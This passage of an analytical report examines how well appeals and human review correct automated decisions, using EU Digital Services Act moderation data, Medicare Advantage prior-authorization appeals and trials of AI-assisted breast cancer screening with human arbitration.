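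Under Article 20, the user can then complain to the platform, which may not decide the complaint solely by automated means. A user who loses can go to an outside dispute body under Article 21. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, count nine certified bodies in eight countries. (Some of these researchers work for one of the bodies, User Rights in Berlin, and the rest work for a company that sells moderation software.) Platforms pay for the process, which should normally take no more than 90 days. The body may first send the user's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision before the body rules. Platforms did so in 35.8% of the cases User Rights completed. Otherwise the body issues a decision, which the platform must consider in good faith.

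### How much of the first pass is automated

In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU, not counting adverts and marketplace listings, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Software made 81% of those removals. On Instagram, software made 86% of 14.3 million removals, according to a parallel report by Meta (2025). Software also closed more than 90% of the accounts that each service shut down.

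The simpler software limits how quickly an account can post, or recognises copies of content Meta has already banned. AI models handle new content and can leave a post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a human reviewer. Before Meta launches a new tool, it logs what the tool would have done and has people check the results. After the launch, Meta monitors how many users appeal and how many win, and engineers may investigate if the numbers look abnormal. Appeals can therefore lead Meta to correct the software as well as individual decisions.

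TikTok automates even more. It removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today (2026). It had 3,738 human moderators for the EU at that point, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

In January 2025 Meta announced steps to allow more speech, and its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a more targeted use of automated systems in an effort to make fewer mistakes. But Meta also plans to shift moderation work to AI. *Instagram reaches 297 million EU users against Facebook's 264 million* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900.

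Figures on automation are approximate because platforms describe the same decisions differently in different places. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with the public database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but labelled no decisions in the database as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its decisions as manual, which the researchers consider implausible because X made practically all of them on the day the user posted the content.

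### Whether people really decide the appeals

Platforms have fewer moderators and many appeals, so users may reasonably wonder whether AI now decides the appeals too. Article 20 forbids this only if AI decides alone. A platform could have AI recommend a ruling and an employee approve it, much as Nevada planned to do with unemployment benefits.

Meta settled half of all complaints on Facebook and Instagram within 0.9 hours, but decisions that fast could still have involved a person. The two services received about 19.4 million complaints about removed content and closed accounts in six months. Meta would need about 380 people working full time to spend one minute on each, or about 1,900 to spend five. It has enough moderators for either, though they also have other work to do. It is harder to say whether someone can judge an appeal properly in a minute.

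Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the Commission's preliminary view that Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions does not comply with the Act, partly because Facebook and Instagram users can't add explanations or evidence to their appeals. If the Commission is right, these appeals lack one of the main benefits that Cohen and colleagues expected, that appellants would supply facts missing from the file.

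### How often people appeal, and how often they win

Platforms first had to use a common reporting template for the second half of 2025. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the reports of the largest services for that period, including search engines and online shops. These services reported outcomes for 45.3 million complaints and at least partly reversed the original decision in 39% of them. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not report their outcomes.

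The table combines Maynard's complaint figures with the action counts that Trujillo and colleagues took from the platforms' reports. The figures for Facebook and Instagram come from Meta's reports for the first half of 2025.

| Platform and action | Actions | Complaints | Complaints per 100 actions | Complaints that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, content removed | 23.8 million | 2.3 million | 9.5 | 35% |
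| Facebook, accounts closed | 108.7 million | 3.8 million | 3.5 | 23% |
| Instagram, content removed | 14.3 million | 1.5 million | 10.4 | 37% |
| Instagram, accounts closed | 43.7 million | 11.9 million | 27.2 | 39% |
| TikTok, all actions | 258.7 million | 15.4 million | 6.0 | 46% |
| YouTube, all actions including adverts | 78.2 million | 7.0 million | 9.0 | 10% |
| Snapchat, all actions | 19.8 million | 0.1 million | 0.7 | 12% |

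These appeal rates are rough. Some complaints concern actions from an earlier period, and the totals for TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat may include complaints from people who had reported someone else's post. The number of actions is also uncertain. TikTok reported 258.7 million actions taken on its own initiative, but the public database contains 169.2 million. Using the database figure would raise TikTok's appeal rate from 6% to about 9%.

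Even so, most actions go unappealed on every platform. Many of these actions are probably correct. Some of the accounts Facebook closes are also presumably fake, so their owners have little reason to complain. Instagram users appeal account closures much more often than Facebook users do, perhaps because more of the closed accounts belong to real people.

Platforms can also discourage appeals. Article 23 of the Act lets them suspend people who repeatedly file manifestly unfounded complaints. According to Maynard, the largest services did so about 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025, and YouTube made 1.52 million of these suspensions. YouTube also rejects about 90% of complaints. It may receive unusually many hopeless appeals or have unusually strict reviewers, and its published figures are consistent with either explanation.

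### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The reversal rate can be misleading, as Meta's figures for different kinds of content on Facebook show, although Maynard calls it the closest thing the Act provides to a platform's own estimate of its error rate.

| Reason for removal | Items removed | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Restored, as a share of all removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1.6 million | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
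| Spam | 10.9 million | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 13.7% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 23.0% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 21.4% | 12% | 2.5% |

Facebook restored about 2.5% of the posts it removed under its cybersecurity policy and the same share of those it removed for hateful conduct. Few people appealed the cybersecurity removals, but almost all who did won. Many more appealed the hateful conduct removals, and most of them lost. Someone who looked only at reversal rates would therefore conclude that nearly all the cybersecurity removals were wrong and most of the hateful conduct removals were right.

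The people who appeal are not a random sample. Someone who posts malicious links for a living may open another account instead, while an ordinary user whose harmless link disappeared has a reason to appeal. People accused of hateful conduct may appeal because they disagree with the rule, even if Facebook applied it correctly. Meta may also have found a fault in its cybersecurity software and restored many posts at once.

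A lenient reviewer will also reverse more decisions than a strict one on the same appeals, whatever the first tier's error rate. New information can also lead to a reversal. The clothing retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5% of complaints and Google Shopping 90.3%, and some of those sellers may have won by sending a document they should have sent at the start. If so, the original decision was reasonable given the information the platform had.

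As a rough guide to accuracy, Meta publishes the share of automated actions that it later reverses. It warns that some restored content broke the rules and that some mistakes are never reversed. The share was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together, but for ordinary Facebook content it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with Italian at 23.1%. The software may be worse at Italian than at Slovenian, or Italian speakers may appeal more often.

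Instagram is an example of how many mistakes can go uncontested. In the first half of 2025, it removed 1.7 million items for nudity or sexual activity and demoted another 1.8 million, showing them to fewer people. The removals drew 364,143 complaints, of which 59% succeeded. The demotions drew only 489, of which 53% succeeded.

Users may care less about a demotion because their post is still there, but that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since Facebook users complained about 17% of nudity demotions. The difference may have more to do with how clearly each service tells users about a demotion and how easily they can appeal it. If Instagram users had complained as often as Facebook users, and won as often as the 489 did, Instagram would have lifted about 170,000 demotions instead of 258. The real number would probably be lower, since people with weaker cases would also appeal.

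Uncontested errors also weaken Meta's checks on its software. If engineers look for an unusual number of appeals, they are unlikely to notice a problem in a tool whose decisions almost nobody appeals. Meta also audits random samples of decisions, and these audits don't depend on complaints.

### Calculating the correction share

For appeals, the correction share (the share of all first-pass mistakes that review corrects) is

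correction share = (chance that a wrong decision is appealed) × (chance that such an appeal succeeds)

Platforms publish neither of these figures, because they don't know which decisions were wrong. They publish appeal and reversal rates for right and wrong decisions together. With an estimate of the error rate, these are enough to calculate an upper limit:

correction share ≤ (appeal rate × reversal rate) / error rate

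Suppose a platform makes 10 million decisions, gets 5% wrong and receives appeals against 1%. Both percentages are illustrative. If it reverses 30% of the appealed decisions, as platforms have done since the Act took effect, the result is as follows.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 10 million × 5% | 500,000 |
| Appeals | 10 million × 1% | 100,000 |
| Reversals | 100,000 × 30% | 30,000 |
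| Largest possible correction share | 30,000 / 500,000 | 6% |

At least 94% of the mistakes would remain, even though appellants win almost a third of the time.

The true share is lower if reviewers sometimes overturn decisions that were right. Suppose they reverse 90% of the wrong decisions they review and 10% of the right ones. For 100,000 appeals to produce 30,000 reversals, 25,000 of the appealed decisions must have been wrong and 75,000 right. Reviewers then correct 22,500 mistakes and make 7,500 new ones. Appeals correct 4.5% of the first tier's mistakes, but the total number of mistakes falls by only 3%.

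In this example, people appeal 5% of the wrong decisions and about 0.8% of the right ones. They are fairly good at knowing when to appeal, so 25% of appealed decisions are wrong, compared with 5% of all decisions. But hiring better appeal reviewers wouldn't help much. Perfect reviewers would raise the share of mistakes that get corrected from 4.5% to 5%, whereas getting people to appeal twice as many of the mistakes would raise it to 9%.

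The limit also depends heavily on the error rate. If only 1% of the platform's decisions were wrong, the same 30,000 reversals could correct up to 30% of its mistakes. A platform can't tell how well its appeals system works without knowing its error rate, which it could estimate from a random audit.

### What platforms' own error rates imply

Trujillo and colleagues list the precision (the share of the software's actions that were right) that each platform reports for its automated moderation. TikTok reports 97.6%. If that applied to all 258.7 million of its actions, about 6.2 million would have been wrong. But TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, which is more than the estimated total number of mistakes.

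TikTok can't have corrected 115% of its mistakes, so dividing one published figure by the other doesn't give a usable correction share. Some of the reversals probably concern other kinds of decision, such as refusals to remove a reported post, and others may have been lenient. TikTok's precision may also be lower than it reports.

The calculation is at least possible for Facebook, which reported a precision of 96% for the second half of 2025. If 4% of its 23.8 million removals in the first half of that year were wrong, it made about 952,000 mistakes. It restored 786,034 items after complaints, so appeals could have corrected at most 83% of the wrongful removals. If 10% of the removals were wrong, the limit falls to 33%.

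Appeals may therefore correct a much larger share of wrongful removals than the 6% in the illustration, because people appeal nearly one removal in ten rather than one decision in a hundred. Many mistakes may still go uncorrected, since tennis players' challenges corrected only about 28% of officials' mistakes on close balls.

### Harmful posts that stay up

Appeals do much less about posts that a platform should have removed. Facebook reported that its software had an overall recall of 52%, meaning that it caught 52% of rule-breaking content, and a precision of 96%, meaning that 96% of its actions were correct. On those figures, for every 100 actions the software takes, 4 are mistakes and it misses about 89 other posts that break the rules. Its failures to act therefore outnumber its wrongful actions by about 22 to 1, although human moderators catch some of the posts it misses.

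Recall is harder to measure than precision, since a platform has to look for violations among posts it left alone. Platforms probably don't all measure it the same way. According to Trujillo and colleagues, TikTok reported a recall of 93.8% and YouTube only 0.15% for its users' content.

Only people who have reported a harmful post can appeal a decision to leave it up. Meta received 1.9 million such appeals about ordinary Facebook content in the first half of 2025. It removed 190,252 items as a result, so about 10% of these appeals succeeded, compared with 35% of appeals from people whose own content Facebook had removed.

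A rough calculation suggests that appeals by people who had reported a post corrected few of the violations left up. If the 52% recall applied to ordinary content in that period, Facebook's software missed about 17 million items that broke the rules. Human moderators removed about 4.5 million items, leaving perhaps 12.7 million, and these appeals would have corrected between 1% and 2% of those. The recall figure covers more than ordinary content and comes from the following six months, so the estimate could be well off. But even if the true share were ten times higher, the appeals would have corrected at most about a fifth of the violations left up.

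Facebook may often have been wrong to leave these posts up, even though it rarely reversed those decisions on appeal. Appeals Centre Europe ruled against platforms in 63% of the disputes about posts left up in which it reviewed the content, compared with 52% of disputes about removed posts. For posts that users had reported as hate speech, it ruled against TikTok 83% of the time, Instagram 74%, Facebook 61% and YouTube 58%.

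These disputes aren't typical either. Three civil society organisations brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 cases about posts left up that the centre reviewed, and won 68% of those they brought. One of them, the Slovak association digiQ, won 84% of its cases. Most of those concerned hate speech in Slovak that platforms' software had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all.

Organisations like digiQ search for harmful posts, learn the platform's rules and take cases through two stages of appeal, which few individual users would do. Their work exposes mistakes that would otherwise go uncontested, but only in the languages and on the subjects they have chosen to work on. If no group monitors hate speech in another small language, a lack of appeals doesn't mean the software handles that language well.

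### What outside dispute bodies add

Very few users take a dispute to an outside body. Maynard counts 14,989 disputes in the second half of 2025, or about one for every 1,800 complaints that users had lost. The bodies decided 7,770 disputes in that period and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them.

That percentage is weak evidence of platforms' accuracy, because users often win by default. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its cases. In 66% of the cases where it expected the platform to supply the restricted content, it had to decide without the necessary information, and users won nearly all of those. Eder and colleagues report that User Rights disagreed with the platform in 72.1% of the cases where it carried out a full legal review.

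The problem is worst for suspended accounts. By March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe had received more than 14,000 requests to review a suspension, more than 5,000 of them within its remit. The centre asks the platform for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules, but usually doesn't get it. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases. Platforms sometimes say they can't find the content or send only the text of the user's profile.

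As a result, the centre fully examined fewer than 150 suspensions, or about 1% of the requests it received. It overturned 35% of these, well below its rate for posts. This sample can't show how often suspensions are wrong, because it is too small and depends too much on what platforms chose to send.

In 2025 YouTube supplied no content for most of its 343 eligible disputes, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* (2025). YouTube argued that it already had its own appeals system and that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data. It has since signed a data-sharing agreement and begun to send content, but it maintains that the Act doesn't cover comments.

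Winning also doesn't guarantee a correction, because the rulings aren't binding. The final outcome matched User Rights' view in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok, but in only about 13% at Meta's platforms. In the disputes brought by the three civil society organisations, Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful of cases in which platforms carried out its decisions. For an outside body, the correction share therefore has a third factor, the chance that the platform complies. If a body recognises 80% of the mistakes that reach it and the platform complies 13% of the time, about 10% of those mistakes are corrected.

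### US health insurance

Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers cover older and disabled Americans, has a similar pattern of appeals. Doctors must get the insurer's approval before it will pay for many expensive treatments, and some insurers use AI to help review the requests. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) found that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

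Almost nine in ten refusals went unappealed, even though these patients have stronger reasons to appeal than most social media users. They know about the refusal, a doctor has recommended the treatment, and their health may depend on getting it.

Appeals overturned about 380,000 refusals, or 9% of the total. The share of mistakes they corrected depends on how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake and 10% of the unappealed refusals were wrong, appeals corrected about half of all wrongful refusals. If the unappealed refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, appeals corrected only 11.5%.

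KFF points out that some of the original requests may have lacked the required paperwork. The insurer would have been correct to refuse those requests at the time, even though the patients needed the treatment and may have had to wait for it.

Appeal and overturn rates also vary widely among insurers. At CVS Health, people appealed 19.9% of refusals, compared with 1.6% at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals. Kaiser overturned 51% of appealed refusals, while Centene overturned 95.5%. So a low appeal rate doesn't always mean that people appeal only their strongest cases.

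The appeal rate rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024. If the earlier appellants had already brought most of the strong cases, the success rate should have fallen as more people appealed. It stayed above 80% every year, which suggests that many of the refusals that nobody appealed would also have been overturned on appeal. This evidence is only suggestive, because enrolment grew and the rules on when insurers may refuse treatment changed during the same period.

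## Who should settle disagreements? Evidence from breast screening

Breast screening programmes eventually learn about many of their mistakes, because a missed cancer tends to cause symptoms or show up at the next screening, whereas health insurers rarely learn whether the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong. In many European programmes, two people also read every mammogram, so researchers can compare the two readings with each other and with what later happened to the woman. Screening is therefore the best measured of the four hierarchies, and the best place to study what happens when AI and a person disagree and someone has to choose between them.

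To recall a woman means to call her back for further tests, which is not what Facebook's "recall" figure measured. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom a programme recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it doesn't recall. Suppose 100 of 10,000 women have cancer, and a programme recalls 75 of them along with 297 healthy women. Its sensitivity is 75% and its specificity is 97%. Because nearly all the women are healthy, a one-point drop in specificity would mean 99 more needless recalls.

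An interval cancer is one diagnosed between screening rounds, after a normal result. Many interval cancers reveal uncontested errors, but some involve no error. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, radiologists in a Swiss programme looked again at the mammograms of women with interval cancers and found no abnormality in 68.9% of cases.

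### Which human reader the AI replaces

*AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2024) compares three uses of AI on 249,402 screenings from Southern Denmark. Two radiologists had read each mammogram without seeing each other's decision, and an arbitrator had settled their disagreements. The researchers ran a commercial AI tool on the same images and simulated using it as the first reader, as the second reader, or to triage cases by risk. In the triage scenario, AI made the final decision on the lowest-risk and highest-risk cases, about half of the total, and the original human decisions stood for the rest.

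| Role of the AI | Human reads | Sensitivity | Share of cases sent to arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 48.8% fewer | No significant change | Up 0.99 points |
| Second reader | 48.7% fewer | Down 1.58 points | Up 1.22 points |
| Triage | 49.7% fewer | Up 1.33 points | Down 0.88 points |

Double reading with AI as the second reader would have missed about 30 more of the 2,033 cancers than ordinary double reading did. The order of reading can't explain this, because neither radiologist saw the other's decision and the AI used the same threshold in both positions. The likely explanation is that the second readers were better. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* reports that Danish programmes usually give the second read to their most experienced radiologists, so replacing them left the less experienced readers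 to work with the AI.

When an institution chooses a tier, the skill of the people AI would replace may therefore matter more than the tier's name. Denmark's health authorities had already recommended replacing first readers if the evidence supported it. Triage performed even better in the simulation, but national guidelines did not allow AI to replace both readers.

An important weakness of the simulation is its assumption that an arbitrator would have been as accurate as usual in cases where the AI disagreed with the remaining radiologist and no real arbitration had taken place. A real arbitrator might trust an AI's opinion more or less than a colleague's. Elhakim and colleagues also chose the AI's thresholds using the same mammograms they tested it on, which can make a tool look better than it is.

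### Two trials of triage

Triage avoids many disagreements because most cases never get a second opinion. In Sweden's MASAI trial, one radiologist read the mammograms that the AI gave a risk score of 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the women in the AI group had a single reader. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologists could see the AI's marks on the image.

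*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, gives the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women (about 82 women), and the double-reading group had 1.76 (about 93). A summary by ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, describes this as a 12% reduction, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The results are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

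The trial did rule out an increase of more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Sensitivity was also higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. An interim analysis had found that radiologists' screen reading fell by 44%. At that stage, the AI group had 41 more cancers detected than the control group and only 44 more recalls, according to Sossavi and colleagues' review of 13 studies.

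MASAI also had an unusual rule for disagreements. If the AI put a woman in the top 1% for risk, the radiologist had to recall her unless the flag was an obvious false alarm. This resembles the "clear error" standard that appeal courts use. The radiologist still made the decision, but the rule favoured the AI when its score was highest.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports on AITIC, a Spanish trial that went further and let AI close cases that no person had read. The researchers applied two strategies in parallel to the same 31,301 women. One was ordinary double reading, and in the other the AI cleared the low-risk images and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women.

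It also recalled 14.8% more women, and published accounts differ on whether the recall rate was noninferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance. Allegretto writes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, "achieving noninferiority", but the paper's abstract reports that it was not noninferior.

The increase was about 220 more recalls and about 30 more cancers found, or roughly seven extra recalls for each extra cancer. The trial's ordinary double reading recalled between seven and eight women for each cancer it found, so the extra recalls found cancer about as often as the usual ones. The rise came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, recalls and cancers found stayed about the same. Interval cancers were not among the trial's primary outcomes, so the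 headline results don't show how many cancers both strategies missed.

The review by Sossavi and colleagues also supports triage over replacing a reader. Across the triage studies, AI made no significant difference to the number of cancers found, and recalls fell by 11%. When AI replaced one of the two readers, the number of cancers found was also about the same, but the change in recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise. The 90% rise came from a simulation that recalled every woman flagged by either the AI or the radiologist. However, most of the 13 studies were simulations, and few had live arbitrators responding to the AI.

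### What arbitrators did with the AI's flags

Warren and colleagues tested this step directly, using the records of 50,000 women from the two London centres. Most of the women had been screened in 2016, so the researchers could see who was diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. After exclusions, 45,602 women remained. Of these, 352 had a cancer found at the original screening, 136 had an interval cancer, and 235 had a cancer found at the next screening.

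The researchers compared two arrangements on these same women. The human arm used the decisions of each mammogram's two original readers. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader with Google's AI tool. Then 22 accredited readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two arms. Each pair examined the images before seeing the earlier decisions, and could tell which cases involved AI. The arbitrators averaged 13.5 years' experience, but only one had used AI before.

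The table shows the share of women whom each arm would have recalled. Before arbitration, this includes anyone whom either reader flagged.

| Group | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancer | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancer found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
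| No cancer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

The human arm scores 100% in the first row because a cancer counted as found at the original screening only if the human arm's readers had found it. The next two rows show whether AI could have led to earlier diagnoses. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 124 of the 371 women whose cancers emerged later, compared with 51 in the human arm. Arbitration reduced these numbers to 31 and 21, shrinking the AI arm's lead from 73 women to 10.

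The AI arm ended up about as accurate as the human arm, with a sensitivity of 49.2% against 48.0% and a specificity of 96.8% against 96.5%. These sensitivities are much lower than MASAI's because the calculation includes cancers that emerged up to 39 months later, including those found at the next screening. Replacing the second reader was therefore safe by this measure, but arbitration removed most of the potential for earlier diagnosis.

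### Why people overruled correct flags

The AI had correctly flagged 93 women with cancer whom the arbitrators decided not to recall. Of these, 28 had interval cancers, 52 had cancers found at the next screening and 13 had cancers found at the original screening.

In many of these cases, the AI correctly flagged the woman but did not mark the right location. Experts had recorded where the cancer was, or where it later appeared, in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had not marked the right place. An arbitrator who looked at the mark and saw healthy tissue had good reason to reject it. In another 20, the AI had marked the cancer but also places where there was none. The 93 cases averaged 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 across all the women with cancer.

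But in 24 of the 84 cases, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else. The arbitrators may have rejected some of these flags because of the women's earlier mammograms, which they could see and the AI did not analyse. Earlier images were available for 75.3% of the 93 women, compared with 50.5% of all the cases arbitrated in the AI arm. A spot that hasn't changed in three years is usually harmless, so earlier mammograms are sensible evidence, even though they were misleading for some of these women.

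The tool also gave arbitrators little help in deciding when to trust it. It drew boxes on the image without showing how suspicious each marked area was or what kind of abnormality it might be. In an end-of-study survey, 15 of 21 arbitrators said they "somewhat trusted" the tool, and 12 thought it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits). Only about one in fifteen arbitrated cases involved cancer, so arbitrators also had to find a few cancers among many false alarms.

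Distrust of AI does not explain all of this. Arbitrators also dismissed 59% of the correct flags on later cancers in the human arm, compared with 75% in the AI arm. These cancers were hard to see, and arbitrators were inclined to reject faint signs whether a human or the AI had flagged them. The Swiss researchers found something similar in an all-human programme. In 26.1% of the interval cancers, radiologists had noticed an abnormality at the previous screening and discussed it at a consensus meeting. They had sent about half of those women for further tests, which did not find the cancer. Further tests might also have missed the cancer in some of the 93 women in London.

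Warren and colleagues suggest displaying a confidence score for each mark, having the AI compare earlier images, and telling arbitrators how past cases turned out. Another suggestion is to recall the woman without arbitration when the AI is very confident. MASAI's rule for the top 1% is milder because a radiologist could still reject an obvious mistake.

### The work that moves to arbitration

Replacing one of the two readers with AI halves the ordinary reading people do but creates more disagreements. In the London study, arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The increase was 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 22% at the centre that arbitrated every proposed recall.

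The centres differed so much partly because their original readers flagged healthy women at different rates. At the centre where arbitrators checked every proposed recall, the two readers together flagged 11.2% of healthy women. At the other centre, where women flagged by both readers went straight to further tests, the readers flagged 6.4%. Readers may flag more freely when they know each flag will be checked, much as tennis officials changed their calls once players could challenge them. After arbitration, the two centres had almost the same specificity.

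Two human readers may also disagree less often because they aren't fully independent. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of 115,973 women, the second reader could see the first reader's decision at four of the five UK services. An AI tool that analyses only the images can't be influenced by that decision. Some of the extra arbitrations may therefore occur because the second opinion is independent, as double reading should ensure.

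Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader at all five services, and found that human reads fell by 46.4% while arbitrations rose by 60.3%. If an arbitration takes *k* times as long as an ordinary read, the time saved is

time saved = reads avoided − *k* × arbitrations added

Using the AI avoided 115,973 reads and added 4,668 arbitrations. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a read (*k* = 5), as the researchers assumed, the net saving equals 92,633 reads, or 32% of the original total. An arbitration would have to take almost 25 times as long as a read to cancel the saving.

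Warren and colleagues estimated larger savings of 36% and 44% at their two centres, also assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a read. But on that assumption, their counts of reads and arbitrations imply a saving of about a third at each centre, much closer to the companion study's result.

Some UK services let radiographers, who are not doctors, read mammograms but not arbitrate. In those services, AI would reduce the radiographers' work but add to that of the senior staff who arbitrate. A programme short of arbitrators could then have longer delays, even though its staff spent fewer hours on screening in total.

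The increase also varies greatly between settings. In the studies Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the effect of replacing a reader ranged from a 21% fall in arbitrations to a 305% rise. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* makes a similar point about recalls, which seem to depend on the AI's threshold and how a programme settles disagreements, not on the algorithm.

Even a carefully chosen threshold can produce too many flags in practice. In 2023 and 2024, Kelly and colleagues ran the AI in the background at 12 London screening sites across two services, using thresholds based on older data. It initially flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers reset the thresholds after about two weeks. They attributed the problem partly to newer X-ray machines and partly to changes in how the human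 readers worked. If the tool had been making real decisions, arbitrators would suddenly have had many more cases to review.

Screen reading also takes up only about 9% of breast radiologists' working time in Norway, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. Halving it would free less than 5% of their time, before allowing for any extra arbitration. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists warned that AI would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists in the UK.

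### AI as an extra reader

GEMINI, the Aberdeen study by de Vries and colleagues, used AI in a way that could add recalls but never cancel them. Human reviewers saw the AI's opinion only if it favoured recall after the ordinary process had ended without one. Their second look at 1,345 such cases found 11 more cancers. Four of the 11 women had already been through ordinary arbitration, so the AI's flag led staff to reconsider cases that colleagues had discussed and dismissed.

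The reviewers had instructions to look for subtle changes as well as plainly suspicious ones. This standard is more generous than asking whether the first decision was clearly wrong, and it may have helped them find cancers that the earlier readers had missed. Still, they rejected 96% of the AI's flags. Their reason for just over half of these rejections was that the image had not changed noticeably since the last mammogram.

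Reviewers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of these cases and up to a minute on another 27%, so an extra look can take much less time than the five ordinary reads that the London researchers assumed for an arbitration. Three of the 11 cancers were among the cases that took 30 seconds or less. But the speed is reassuring only if the reviewers were right not to recall the other women, and the study does not yet have the three years of follow-up needed to check. In London, about 3% of the AI flags that arbitrators rejected belonged to women whose cancers emerged later. At that rate, about 40 of the 1,290 women not recalled in Aberdeen would have such cancers. The two studies used different AI tools, so the true number could be quite different.

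Used alone, the extra read increased recalls by 11.3% and the reading workload by 6%. De Vries and colleagues therefore also simulated replacing the second reader with AI whenever neither the AI nor the first reader recommended a recall. A person would still do the second read if either recommended one, and the extra review of cases flagged only by AI would remain. This combination kept the 10.4% gain in cancers found and left the recall rate about the same. It reduced human reads by 31% if one person did each extra review, but only by 19% if three did.

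A stricter threshold would have reduced the number of extra reads from 1,345 to 896 and still found 10 of the 11 cancers. The other 449 reads found one more cancer. A programme with few arbitrators might reasonably choose the stricter threshold, while one with time to spare might keep the looser one.

### What the last word is worth

The London results allow a rough estimate of arbitration's benefits and harms. Without it, the AI arm would have recalled every woman whom either the first reader or the AI flagged, including about 5,300 without cancer. Arbitration reduced that number to about 1,440, sparing some 3,860 women needless tests and worry. But the arbitrators also dismissed 117 women with cancer whom the first reader, the AI or both had flagged. They spared about 33 women without cancer for each woman with cancer whom they failed to recall.

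Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much harm a needless recall does compared with a delayed diagnosis. After arbitration, the programme recalled about four healthy women for each woman with cancer, so the cases that arbitrators rejected were far less likely to be cancer than those they kept. Recalling all the rejected cases would have required many more appointments, and further tests would probably still have missed some of the 117 cancers. On these figures, human arbitration was valuable even though it discarded most of the AI's early warnings.

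The arbitrators were also usually right when they overruled the AI. The woman had no cancer in 2,307 of these 2,400 cases (96%), and had cancer in the other 93. But so few of the flagged women had cancer that someone who rejected every AI flag without looking at the image would also have been right most of the time.

Better arbitration may therefore be more useful than taking the decision away from people. If the arbitrators had recalled half of the 93 women without recalling any more healthy ones, they would have identified about one more cancer per 1,000 women screened, roughly the gain from the extra read in Aberdeen. A more sensitive AI tool would have added little in London unless the arbitrators had accepted more of its correct flags. Kelly and colleagues calculated that replacing the second reader would raise cancer detection by at least 17.7%, but they counted flags before arbitration.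 In the London study, the final detection rate rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000, which could be due to chance.

None of these studies tested whether AI should arbitrate between two people. The evidence does suggest that a human arbitrator needs to see the AI's confidence as well as its yes or no, and will otherwise sometimes overrule it wrongly. In the reader experiment described earlier, as in London, people dismissed some cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

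Larger trials should produce better evidence. In November 2026, England launched one that should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Learning how many interval cancers follow will still take time.

### When nobody ever learns the truth

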